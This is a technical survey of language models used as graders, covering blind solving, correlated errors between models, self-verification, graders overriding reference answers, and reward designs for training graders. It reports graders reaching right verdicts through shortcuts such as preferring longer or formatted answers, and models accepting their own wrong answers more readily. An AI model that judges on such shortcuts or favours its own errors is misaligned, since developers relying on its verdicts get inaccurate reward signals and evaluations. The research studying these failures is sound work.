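| Method | Correct candidates rejected (of 600) | Wrong candidates accepted (of 400) | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind solving, s = 0.9 | 60 | 12 | 92.8% |
| Blind solving, s = 0.68 | 192 | 38 | 77.0% |
| Blind solving, s = 0.5 | 300 | 60 | 64.0% |
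| Reference-free grading | 30 | 200 | 77.0% |

The two methods make the same number of errors, 230 each, when s is about 0.68. Of the reference-free grader's errors, 200 are false accepts, while 192 of the blind solver's are false rejects. A developer who mainly wants to avoid accepting wrong answers might prefer blind solving even at s = 0.5, where it accepts 60 wrong candidates instead of 200. Someone marking students' exams would not, because at that level it rejects half of the correct answers.

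The break-even point also depends on c. It falls to 0.62 if the grader never repeats a candidate's mistake and rises to 0.77 if it always does.

The share of correct candidates matters much more. If 90 percent of the candidates are correct, blind solving needs an s of 0.90 to match the reference-free grader. If only 20 percent are correct, it needs just 0.07, because almost any wrong answer from the grader still leads it to reject a wrong candidate. But a grader with an s of 0.07 would also reject 93 percent of the correct candidates. The break-even point for balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on the share of correct candidates, is about 0.58. Lin and colleagues found a threshold of about half the questions on MMLU-Pro, although they measured F1 and their graders read the candidates.

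Overall accuracy can also rise while false accepts increase. Suppose the grader still solves 900 of the 1,000 problems, but now solves 580 of the 600 with correct candidates and 320 of the 400 with wrong ones. It rejects 20 correct candidates instead of 60 and accepts 24 wrong ones instead of 12, so its overall accuracy rises from 92.8 to 95.6 percent.

### How often do two models make the same mistake?

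Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured c for real models using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The Helm leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the Hugging Face leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option.

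The average was 60 percent on Helm, where picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for random picks. So on both, c was well above the 0.3 used in the invented case. Raising c to 0.6 in that case moves the break-even point from 0.68 to 0.73. Open-ended questions allow many more wrong answers, which might lower c, but Kim and colleagues didn't test them.

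Models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. One possible reason accurate models share more mistakes is that the questions they still miss have an especially tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key.

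Using a grader from another company therefore has limited benefit. After accounting for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on their mistakes more often than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and about 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

Kim and colleagues then treated the most accurate model from each company as a grader and marked every other model by whether its answers matched the grader's. This is blind solving on multiple-choice questions. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones. Some graders also greatly overrated models from their own company.

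In an invented example, a grader gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and marks the answers of two models, one weaker and one stronger than itself. When the grader and a model are both wrong, they give the same answer 60 percent of the time.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model gets right | 700 | 900 |
| Questions the model and the grader both get right | 670 | 780 |
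| Questions they both get wrong | 170 | 80 |
| Same wrong answer | 102 | 48 |
| Measured score | 77.2% | 82.8% |

The weaker model gains 102 points for mistakes it shares with the grader and loses 30 for correct answers where the grader was wrong. The stronger model gains 48 and loses 120. The measured gap between the two models is less than 6 percentage points, although the true gap is 20. The grader's own answers would score 100 percent. Blind solving is therefore a poor way to measure models that are better than the grader.

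### Graders from other model families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* compared graders from the same family as the solver (for example, two Llama 3 models of different sizes) with graders from other families. The study used 37 models and nine sets of problems, and measured how useful a grader is by its *verifier gain*:

verifier gain = share of accepted candidates that are correct − share of all candidates that are correct

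Gains were largest when the grader and the solver came from different model families and smallest when a model graded its own answers. As models became better at solving problems, they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Mathematics and logic puzzles gave larger gains than questions of fact, probably because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as answering the question.

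Strong models may gain little from grading themselves because they already check their work while solving, which leaves few mistakes that the same model could find in another check. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73 percent from DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2 percent from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The results support using a grader from a different model family. But the graders in this study read the candidate's solution, so the results don't show how much of the benefit would remain if graders worked out their own answers without seeing it.

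Verifier gain can also be misleading for blind solving. In the invented case with s = 0.5, blind solving accepts 300 correct candidates and 60 wrong ones, so 83 percent of those accepted are correct, a gain of 23 points. A system that discards rejected candidates without replacing them gets that benefit, but one that keeps drawing new candidates until one passes always ends up with the grader's own answer, which is right only half the time.

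Using several graders doesn't remove shared mistakes either. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, reports a finding by Kohli that nine graders from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones. The calculation uses the number of graders, k, and the average correlation between their errors, r:

effective number of votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Shu's own panel of seven graders judged programs without running them. The average correlation between graders was 0.28, so their seven votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

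Running tests helped more. When the panel split four to three, Shu replaced one vote on the winning side with the result of running a fifth of the program's tests, and the panel's accuracy rose from 82.4 to 85.6 percent. Those tests alone scored 87.6 percent, but they had an advantage because they came from the same test suite that defined whether a program was correct.

### When a model checks its own answers

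Shared mistakes are most common when the same model writes and grades the answers. In *Verification Mirage*, six small open models checked their own answers to questions about medical images. When they solved a problem again with their wrong answer hidden, the second answer matched the original error or was compatible with it in 79.0 percent of cases.

The results give rough values for s and c. On problems where the first answer was wrong, s was about 0.08. Of the 1,378 second answers that were also wrong, 1,138 repeated the first mistake or were compatible with it, so c was about 0.83. With these values, the formula gives a false-accept rate of about 76 percent.

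The next table compares four ways of checking the answers, with results averaged over six models and five datasets. The false-reject rates are calculated from the study's other two figures.

| Method | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the answer is correct | 72.9% | 16% | 55.5% |
| Solve again with the answer hidden, then compare | 89.6% | 5% | 52.6% |
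| Describe the image before seeing the answer, then judge | 58.9% | 26% | 57.8% |
| MirageCheck (the study's own method) | 39.5% | 38% | 61.2% |

The model accepted even more wrong answers when it solved the problem again to check its answer than when it was asked whether that answer was correct. A model that answers the same question twice usually gives the same answer, right or wrong, so it accepts nearly everything when it checks this way.

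The models were also more lenient toward their own mistakes when they could see the answers. Each of the six judged wrong answers from all six, with no indication of which model had written them. After adjusting for each model's general leniency and how convincing its errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the grader had written it. The models also favoured their own correct answers, but on average the preference was about 7 percentage points stronger for wrong ones.

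### Checking one detail

The study's proposed repair, MirageCheck, asks the model to check one visible detail that would settle the matter. It applies only to answers that the model has already accepted. Suppose the question is where a chest X-ray shows an abnormal patch, and the candidate is "left lung". The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the candidate. Suppose it now says "right lung".
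2. In the *Contrast* step, the model sees the two answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would tell them apart, such as "On which side of the chest is the patch?"
3. In the *Measure* step, a fresh call to the model sees the image and this question but neither answer, and records what the image shows.
4. In the *Bind* step, the model reads the recorded observation and picks the answer it supports. The two answers appear in random order, and the model doesn't know which is the candidate.

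The candidate stays accepted only if the model picks it in the last step. The second answer helps decide what to look for, but it doesn't count as a vote against the first.

Hiding the answers matters because the models could approve contradictory ones. In one test, the researchers took 255 questions on which Phi-4, one of the six models, had accepted an answer, and proposed a different answer to each. Phi-4 also accepted the new answer in 187 cases. On 68 of the questions, one answer was "yes" and the other "no", and Phi-4 accepted both on 63 of those.

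Another experiment suggests that the choice of detail also matters. Five models judged whether statements about an image were true, such as that a marked box lay in its left half. They were right in 57 percent of attempts when given the box's horizontal position, which settles that question. They were right in 44 percent when given its vertical position, which is true but irrelevant, and in 48 percent when given no extra fact. The low score even with the deciding fact shows that these graders were weak.

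MirageCheck had the lowest false-accept rate and the highest balanced accuracy of the four methods in the table. Its false-accept rate was 19 points lower than the next best method's by the table's averages, though the figure in the paper's summary is 14.6. But MirageCheck also rejected well over a third of the correct answers, and its balanced accuracy was only 11 points above guessing. It needed about nine model requests per answer.

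The extra requests alone don't explain the gain. On two of the datasets, the researchers compared MirageCheck with a procedure that solved each problem nine times and checked whether the attempts agreed with the candidate. In cases where every method gave a verdict, this procedure accepted 99.6 percent of the wrong answers, while MirageCheck accepted 55.8 percent.

MirageCheck builds each test from a disagreement between the model's two answers, so it is less clear how it catches an error that the second answer repeats. Rejecting any accepted answer that the second answer contradicted lowered the false-accept rate on one dataset from 72.5 to 64.9 percent, while MirageCheck lowered it to 40.3 percent.

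The researchers also used the verdicts as feedback, letting each model revise its answers over five rounds. With ordinary checking, average accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.6 percent. With MirageCheck it stayed at 41.3 percent, so the better checks prevented the drop but didn't help the models get more answers right.

### When the grader overrides the reference

A grader that is given a correct reference answer can also make errors, because it may rely on its own wrong answer instead of the reference.

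*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely 13 graders follow a reference by replacing correct references with false ones. For example, one question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the researchers changed the reference from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. The grader's instructions define a correct answer as one that matches the reference, so it should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan". The researchers used only false references that the graders themselves judged wrong.

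The table shows the share of verdicts that followed the reference on two of the four sets of questions. NQ-Open contains questions people typed into a search engine, and SciQ contains science questions. The false references here were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name.

| Grader | NQ-Open: original reference | NQ-Open: false reference | SciQ: original reference | SciQ: false reference |
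|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6% | 64.2% | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 96.5% | 59.2% | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.5% | 69.7% | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 98.7% | 91.5% | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 97.6% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the false reference, accepting only 26.8 percent of them on NQ-Open and 14.0 percent on SciQ. Larger models weren't consistently better at following the reference, but GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B did much better than most, so the problem may be smaller in current graders.

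More plausible false references, such as another famous goalkeeper in a question about goalkeepers, caused smaller drops, as did questions about facts that change quickly. Both patterns suggest that graders override a reference mainly when they are confident it is wrong.

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The figures below show how many percentage points its accuracy fell when a random false reference replaced the original, so smaller is better.

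| Prompt | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| Instruction to rely only on the reference | 22.5 | 34.1 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Worked examples with false references | 33.3 | 49.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40.3 | 66.2 | 15.7 | 35.0 |
| Majority vote over several reasoned verdicts | 42.7 | 65.4 | 16.7 | 39.6 |

A direct instruction helped on every set but left large drops. Step-by-step reasoning made the drop larger on three of the four sets. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had changed a right verdict to a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had overridden the reference with its own knowledge. In the Mowgli example, it labelled the reference incorrect, gave Shere Khan as the right answer and rejected the candidate. When the false references were plausible, however, reasoning reduced the drop on all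 four sets.

A grader that rejects the false reference "Bing Russell" is ignoring its instructions but is right about the book. The experiment shows that graders may overrule a reference, which is a problem when the reference is right and the grader's belief is wrong or out of date.

Lee and colleagues also tested graders on questions where the grader's own answer differed from the original reference, replacing the reference with the grader's answer. The graders were about equally accurate with either reference. They may have followed the original because they were unsure of their own answers, which would also explain why human references helped so much in Krumdick and colleagues' study on questions the graders had got wrong. Graders may therefore override correct references less often in practice than the results with false references suggest.

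The same test implies that a grader will usually follow a reference answer it worked out itself, even when that answer is wrong. The reference matches what the model already treats as correct, so the grader has little basis for rejecting it.

### Why VerifyBench tells graders not to solve the problem

VerifyBench, the collection that Yan and colleagues used to test math-verify, also tests language models as graders. The graders are prompted to judge only whether the candidate's final answer agrees with a supplied reference. The prompt includes the instruction "Don't verify the correctness of the answer by yourself", which is the opposite of telling a grader to solve the problem first.

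Yan and colleagues don't explain the instruction, but it fits the purpose of VerifyBench, which measures how well graders match answers to references, as they would when supplying rewards in training. A grader that solved the problem itself would have a second answer to compare with the candidate, usually a less reliable one than the reference. The extra work would add nothing if the grader's answer agreed with the reference, and if it didn't, the grader might follow its own answer, as GPT-4o did in the experiments with false references.

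Without the reference, 11 of 12 grader models became less accurate, by 5.6 to 19 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8 to 78.9 percent, though the prompt without a reference didn't include an instruction to solve the problem first.

Even if a grader shouldn't solve the original problem, it still needs some mathematical skill to work out whether two answers are equivalent. GPT-4o judged 94.8 percent of numerical answers correctly, but only 87.1 percent of answers with several values, partly because graders often reject a correct list if its order differs from the reference. They also reject correct equations written in a different form.

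Telling a grader to follow the reference makes sense only if the reference is right and complete. If it is wrong, a grader that obeys will reject correct answers and accept any that repeat the error. Developers can look for such errors by having a strong model solve the problems without seeing the references, then asking a person to check the cases where the two answers differ. The grader can then follow the corrected references.

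## Can a grader be trained to solve before it judges?

Telling a grader to solve the problem first may not be enough when it has no trustworthy reference answer, so developers can also train it with reinforcement learning. The grader is then the policy, and it receives a reward for each judgment it writes. What it learns depends on which parts of the judgment affect the reward.

### Rewarding only the verdict

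The usual reward depends only on the verdict. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes two graders trained this way, RRM-7B and RRM-32B. Both started from models that already reasoned at length, and their training pairs came from a collection of about 420,000. In each round the grader reads a question and two candidate answers, writes out its reasoning and picks one:

reward = +1 if the grader picks the better answer, −1 if it doesn't

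For comparison, the researchers trained versions that give a verdict without reasoning. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a widely used test of graders, RRM-7B picked the better answer 90.0 percent of the time, while the version without reasoning did so 79.5 percent of the time. The larger models scored 98.3 percent with reasoning and 90.9 percent without. A grader can therefore make good use of reasoning even when only its verdict earns a reward.

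Under the RRM prompt, the grader has to analyze the two candidates but not work out its own answer. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that step to the prompt. The grader first decides whether the question calls for reasoning or is ordinary chat. If it calls for reasoning, the grader solves it, writes its answer in a marked place and compares the candidates with it. For chat, it writes a list of weighted criteria instead. The reward is still +1 or −1 for the verdict alone, so a grader that solves the question wrongly but picks the better candidate still gets +1.

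Most of RM-R1's improvement on reasoning questions came from the verdict reward. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model judged 86.3 percent of RewardBench's reasoning pairs correctly. Training with the verdict reward raised this to 94.4 percent, and adding the instructions to classify the task and write a solution or criteria raised it to 96.3 percent. The final RM-R1, which was first trained to imitate about 8,700 judgments from stronger models, scored 95.2 percent on these pairs but had the best overall RewardBench score of these versions.

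Training a model to judge answers can also make it better at solving problems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 40,000 pairs of answers about images. Reaching the correct verdict counted for 90 percent of the reward and following the format for the rest, and the prompt never asked the model to work out its own answer. Yet its average score on nine tests of reasoning about images rose from 43.2 to 45.8. One plausible reason is that working out the answer is often the best way to get the verdict right.

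### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Suppose a training pair uses the earlier example of a price that falls by 20 percent and then rises by 20 percent. The correct answer happens to have headings and the wrong one doesn't. A grader that works out 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 earns +1, and so does a grader that picks the correct answer because it has headings.

The training method used for both RRM and RM-R1, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes the consequence easy to calculate. The grader writes several judgments of the same pair, and the software compares each reward with the others in the group:

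advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The update makes judgments with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In a hypothetical group of eight judgments, five reach the right verdict, but two of those five contain a wrong solution. A verdict-only reward gives all five an advantage of +0.77, so the update reinforces the two with wrong solutions as strongly as the other three.

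This training soon discourages pure guessing, because over many pairs a guess is wrong as often as it is right. Shortcuts last longer because they can be right more often than not. If the longer answer is correct in 70 percent of the training pairs, choosing it earns a positive reward on average.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example of a grader reaching the right verdict for poor reasons. A user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Human experts preferred the second of two responses, partly because the first exceeded the limit and never named the product. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second, but praised its emoji, its labelled options and its heading, which described the advertisements as under 100 characters. It matched none of the experts' four reasons. The larger o3 made the same choice and matched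 three of them.

To measure how common this is, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026, *R-Align*) had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each correct verdict and check whether the grader's explanation identified the same decisive differences. On three sets of preference pairs, between 37 and 62 percent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this check, compared with 20 to 40 percent for Qwen3-14B, which had no special training as a grader. The two graders' accuracy differed by less than one point on every set.

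These two graders have different base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. In a more direct test, Qwen3-14B itself was trained with a verdict-only reward, and the share of right verdicts with failed explanations rose by 7 to 9 points on each set. The share barely changed in an 8-billion-parameter version. A failed explanation doesn't prove that the grader reached its verdict for a bad reason, because graders' explanations often leave out what influenced them, and these explanations were judged against Gemini's. Still, the results give little reason to expect that rewarding right verdicts will automatically produce sound reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also criticises existing methods for expecting this.

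### Solve-to-Judge: half the reward for the grader's own solution

Sun and colleagues, who measured the solve-to-judge gap, propose rewarding the grader for its own solution as well as its verdict. Their method, Solve-to-Judge, uses a commit-first prompt, and a program compares the grader's committed answer with the true one. The grader receives 0.5 for a correct answer and another 0.5 for a correct verdict.

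| Grader's own solution | Verdict | Verdict-only reward | Solve-to-Judge reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

(The verdict-only column uses 0 instead of −1 for a wrong verdict, which makes no difference to the advantages in GRPO.)

Suppose that one of the three judgments with a wrong verdict in the invented group of eight contains a correct solution. Under the Solve-to-Judge reward, the three judgments with both a correct solution and a correct verdict have an advantage of +1.12. The advantage of the two with a correct verdict but a wrong solution falls from +0.77 to −0.16, so the update now makes them slightly less likely.

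Some training questions, such as requests for creative writing, have no true answer. For these, the grader writes its own response, and a separate reward model scores that response and both candidates. The grader earns the 0.5 if its response scores closer to the better candidate than to the worse one. For example, if the better candidate scores 8 and the worse one 4, any response scoring above 6 earns the 0.5.

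The separate reward model can be wrong too, so Sun and colleagues use it only on pairs where it agrees with the human label. On other pairs, the grader's reward depends only on its verdict. This filter drops the reward model's scores on pairs it clearly misjudges, but the model might still overrate a long or polished response from the grader.

### What the extra reward achieved

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 pairs covering mathematics, general knowledge and human preferences. Its average accuracy on four collections of judging tasks rose from 66.9 to 72.7 percent. This was the highest average among graders of similar size in the comparison, but other graders did better on three of the four collections.

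The solve-to-judge gap fell from 37.3 to 21.1 percent. It fell most in competition mathematics, from 33.7 to 12.1 percent. In graduate-level science, it fell from 44.5 to 32.5 percent.

A version of RM-R1 built on the same base model had a gap of 31.2 percent. It is also prompted to give a solution, but its reward does not depend on whether the solution is right. It was trained on 72,700 pairs, more than three times as many. The two graders also differ in their data and training procedure, so Sun and colleagues ran a more controlled test that changed only the reward.

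| Reward during training | Accuracy on questions with right answers | Accuracy on human preferences | Solve-to-judge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% | 60.4% | 37.3% |
| Own solution only | 53.4% | 52.5% | 44.5% |
| Verdict only | 62.5% | 62.7% | 30.4% |
| Both | 65.5% | 64.3% | 21.1% |

Rewarding only the solution made the grader worse at judging than it was before training, and its accuracy fell close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The reward did not depend on the grader's judgment, so it did not reinforce careful judging or use of the solution.

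Adding the solution reward to the verdict reward lowered the gap by a further 9.3 points, but raised accuracy by only 3.0 points on questions with right answers and 1.6 on preferences. Repeating the experiment would be useful because these accuracy gains are small and Sun and colleagues report no margins of error. The gap also depends on which problems the grader can solve, so a change in that set could account for part of the fall. Their detailed table gives solve accuracy for the 12 existing graders but not for the new one.

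Training on mathematics alone reduced the gap to 20.9 percent, so adding general-knowledge and preference data didn't help on that measure. But training on mathematics alone also lowered accuracy on human preferences from the untrained model's 60.4 percent to 54.7 percent. Adding the other data raised that accuracy to 64.3 percent. Training a grader only on problems with checkable answers could therefore make it worse at judging other kinds of answers.

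### PhyCritic: a self-prediction reward

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhyCritic*, apply the same idea to graders that judge answers about images and videos of the physical world, such as what a robot should do next. They call the grader's own answer its self-prediction. (Elsewhere, as in Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, "self-prediction" means that a model predicts the score its own output will receive.)

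In one example, the goal is to cook vegetables in an oven, and the video shows that the tray is already inside and the door is closed. The grader works through the task as follows:

1. It reads the question and both candidates, reasons about the video and writes its own answer, here "Press the oven start button".
2. It compares the candidates, with an instruction to use its own answer as a reference. The first candidate also says to press the start button, while the second says to push the tray into the oven.
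3. It gives its verdict, which here favours the first candidate.

The reward for each judgment is a weighted sum:

reward = 0.2 × self-prediction + 0.7 × verdict + 0.1 × format

The self-prediction term is 1 if the grader's own answer matches the true answer and 0 otherwise. The verdict term is 1 if the grader picks the better candidate. The format term is 1 if the reply contains all the required parts in their marked places, and 0.5 if it has a verdict but lacks some of the other parts.

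Training starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that accepts images and video, and has two stages. The first lasts 80 steps and teaches the model only to answer questions about the physical world. The second trains the resulting model for 300 more steps with the full reward on 3,258 pairs of candidate answers from seven models. GPT-4o checked each candidate against the true answer, and each pair contains one correct and one wrong candidate. The researchers also balanced the candidates' lengths, which makes it harder for the grader to succeed by preferring long answers.

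On PhyCritic-Bench, a new set of 225 pairs about robotics and driving, the trained grader picked the correct candidate 68.0 percent of the time, up from 51.6 percent before training. GPT-4o scored 64.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 78.2 percent. The grader's accuracy rose less on two general collections of image questions, from 53.2 to 57.3 percent and from 64.0 to 65.9 percent. The grader also got better at answering physical questions itself, and its score on a separate test rose from 54.3 to 63.9 percent.

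### How much did the self-prediction reward contribute?

Xiong and colleagues trained several other versions to find out which parts of the method mattered.

| Version | Judging (PhyCritic-Bench) | Answering physical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 54.3% |
| Trained only to answer questions | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| Trained only to judge | 62.2% | 57.1% |
| Both stages, without writing its own answer before judging | 64.4% | 62.6% |
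| Both stages, own answer written but not rewarded | 65.8% | 63.5% |
| Full PhyCritic | 68.0% | 63.9% |

As in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, training a model only to solve problems did little to improve its judging. Its accuracy rose by 8.8 percentage points on the physical questions but by only 1.1 points when judging the pairs.

The self-prediction reward raises the score from 65.8 to 68.0 percent, the last step in the table. On 225 pairs, that is about five more correct verdicts, which could easily be chance. Removing both the reward and the written answer led to about eight fewer correct verdicts than the full method. Both versions without the reward also scored lower on a general collection of image questions, but by less than one point.

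The results for different weights also cast doubt on the self-prediction reward. With a weight of 0.1 on self-prediction, the grader scored 65.8 percent, the same as without the reward. Weights of 0.3 and 0.4 gave 66.2 and 65.3 percent. Only a weight of 0.2 did clearly better, and the researchers chose it partly for its score on this benchmark. Choosing a weight this way tends to exaggerate its advantage. PhyCritic is therefore good evidence that training on verdicts and physical questions can greatly improve a small grader, but weak evidence that the self-prediction reward helps.

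Both PhyCritic and the main version of Solve-to-Judge need correct answers for their training questions. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their method on open-ended tasks. The trained grader doesn't need the correct answer when it judges new candidates.

### Does the verdict follow from the grader's own answer?

Solve-to-Judge and PhyCritic reward the grader's answer and its verdict separately, then add the two rewards. Neither total depends on whether the grader used its answer to reach the verdict. On the graph problem whose answer is 10, a grader could write "10", ignore it, pick the correct candidate because it has tidy headings, and earn the full reward. If it wrote "10" and then chose the candidate whose answer is 4, it would still earn half the Solve-to-Judge reward, even though the method is meant to prevent this kind of error.

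The next table uses the same invented group of eight judgments and shows the advantage of each kind under four rewards. The last column shows a stricter rule that gives a reward of 1 only if both the solution and the verdict are right.

| Own solution | Verdict | Number in group | Verdict only | Solve-to-Judge | PhyCritic | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 3 | +0.77 | +1.12 | +0.96 | +1.29 |
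| Wrong | Right | 2 | +0.77 | −0.16 | +0.43 | −0.77 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1.29 | −0.16 | −0.89 | −0.77 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | −1.29 | −1.44 | −1.42 | −0.77 |

Because PhyCritic weights the verdict heavily, a right verdict with a wrong solution still has a positive advantage in this group. Solve-to-Judge slightly discourages such judgments, but it also barely penalises a grader that solves the problem and then picks the wrong candidate.

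An additive reward can still indirectly teach a grader to use its own answer, if doing so makes more verdicts right. Suppose a grader solves 80 percent of the training problems. It picks the matching candidate when its answer is right and guesses on the rest, so 90 percent of its verdicts are right. Its average Solve-to-Judge reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85. If it ignored its answer and always chose the longer candidate, which was right 60 percent of the time, its average reward would be only 0.70. But if the longer candidate was right 95 percent of the time, this shortcut would raise the average reward to 0.875. The reward's effect therefore depends on the training pairs as well as the formula, which is a good reason to balance the candidates' lengths, as Xiong and colleagues did.

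Both papers provide some evidence that training strengthens the link between a grader's own answer and its verdict. For Solve-to-Judge, the evidence is mainly that the gap shrank, along with one transcript in which the trained grader solves the graph problem and uses its result to reject the wrong candidate. But the grader still misjudges about a fifth of the pairs whose problems it can solve. Sun and colleagues don't say how often this happens because it reaches the right answer while judging but gives a verdict that contradicts it, and how often because it solves the problem worse with the candidates in view.

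Xiong and colleagues used a chi-square test to check whether PhyCritic's verdicts tend to be right when its own answers are right. The statistic was 51.07 after the first training stage and 161.76 after the second. Either value would be extremely unlikely if the correctness of the verdicts were unrelated to the correctness of the answers. If the test covered the 225 pairs in PhyCritic-Bench, these values correspond to correlations of about 0.48 and 0.85.

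The association is strong, but it doesn't establish the direction of influence. PhyCritic receives both candidates before it writes its own answer. If it favored one candidate from the start, copied that candidate's answer and then judged that the candidate matched, its own answer and its verdict would also be right or wrong together. Easy questions would also strengthen the association, because a grader tends to answer and judge them correctly.

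A more direct test would change the grader's written answer and let it continue from there. If PhyCritic had written "Press the oven start button", researchers could replace this with "Push the tray into the oven" and see whether the verdict switched to the other candidate. Neither paper reports such a test. The test would resemble the experiment in which Lee and colleagues gave graders false references, except that the false answer would appear to be the grader's own.

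### Rewards that also cover the reasons

Some newer methods give no reward for a right verdict with bad reasons. In R-Align, Lai and colleagues give a grader a reward of 1 only if its verdict is right and another model judges that its explanation identifies the decisive differences. After this training, 15 to 29 percent of Qwen3-14B's right verdicts had explanations that failed the check, compared with 29 to 47 percent after training that rewarded only the verdict. Its accuracy was the same as after verdict-only training on one set of preference pairs, and 0.8 and 3.9 points higher on the other two.

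*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* multiplies the two parts instead of adding them:

reward = score for the reasons × score for the verdict

The score for the reasons depends on how many of the human experts' reasons the grader gives and how high it ranks them. The grader gets no reward if its verdict is wrong or if none of its reasons match the experts'. Training with this reward raised accuracy to 87.1 percent on RM-Bench and 82.0 percent on JudgeBench, 3 and 7 points higher than training on the verdict alone.

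These rewards require a record of the right reasons for every training pair, written by people or a strong model. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by checking whether a grader's explanation is valid and consistent with its verdict. When several judgments of a pair reach the same correct verdict, the method trains the grader to prefer the better-justified ones. This comes closest to rewarding a grader for basing its verdict on its explanation, although the grader could still learn to write a consistent explanation for a choice it made on other grounds.

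### Training graders on small visual errors

Another approach changes the training pairs so that shortcuts no longer work. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied graders that accept well-written answers whose descriptions of an image are false. Suppose an image shows three red cups, and an answer reasons fluently about four. A grader can fail to mark the answer down for either of two reasons:

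- **Insufficient perception.** The grader miscounts the cups itself.
- **Response anchoring.** The grader counts three cups when asked directly, but still prefers the answer that says four.

Response anchoring is the visual counterpart of the solve-to-judge gap. Park and colleagues measured both failures by pairing correct answers with copies in which only a visual detail was wrong, and separately asking each grader about that detail.

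| Grader | Right verdicts | Errors from insufficient perception | Errors from response anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B (Flex-Judge after the new training) | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The untrained graders had read the image correctly when asked in more than half of the cases they misjudged. They did much better when the false description came with faulty reasoning, which suggests that they often relied on the text to detect a bad answer.

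The training set contains about 3,000 examples, each with three versions of an answer. The first is correct. A model creates the second by changing a visual detail, such as a colour, a number or a position, while keeping the reasoning fluent. The third has both a false detail and faulty reasoning. An automatic check removes edits that don't change the intended detail.

The grader must rank the three versions in that order. It earns a reward of 1 for the exact order, 2/3 or 1/3 for partly correct orders, and 0 for the reverse order or a reply in the wrong format. The first two versions differ mainly in a visual detail, so the grader can get little help from fluency in choosing between them.

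This training reduced response-anchoring errors from 14.1 to 7.6 percent of verdicts without asking the grader to write its own answer first or rewarding it for doing so. However, the test used the same kind of edits as the training, so the grader may have partly learned to look for altered colours and numbers.

Its agreement with people on ordinary answers improved less. Across 14 kinds of image task, the average correlation between Flex-Judge's scores and human scores rose from about 0.30 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4o. (The paper gives higher overall figures for Flex-Judge, 0.404 before training and 0.466 after, which are not averages of its results for the 14 tasks.)

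Park and colleagues also compared their edited answers with ordinary preference pairs, using 10,000 training examples in each case. On the paper's overall measure, ordinary pairs raised the correlation from 0.404 to 0.454, and edited pairs to 0.458. Having the grader rank all three versions instead of comparing pairs raised it to 0.476. Most of the gain in general agreement therefore came from training on preferences of any kind. The comparison didn't measure response anchoring, where the edited answers would have the clearest advantage.

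## Does the method hold when a model is trained against the grader?

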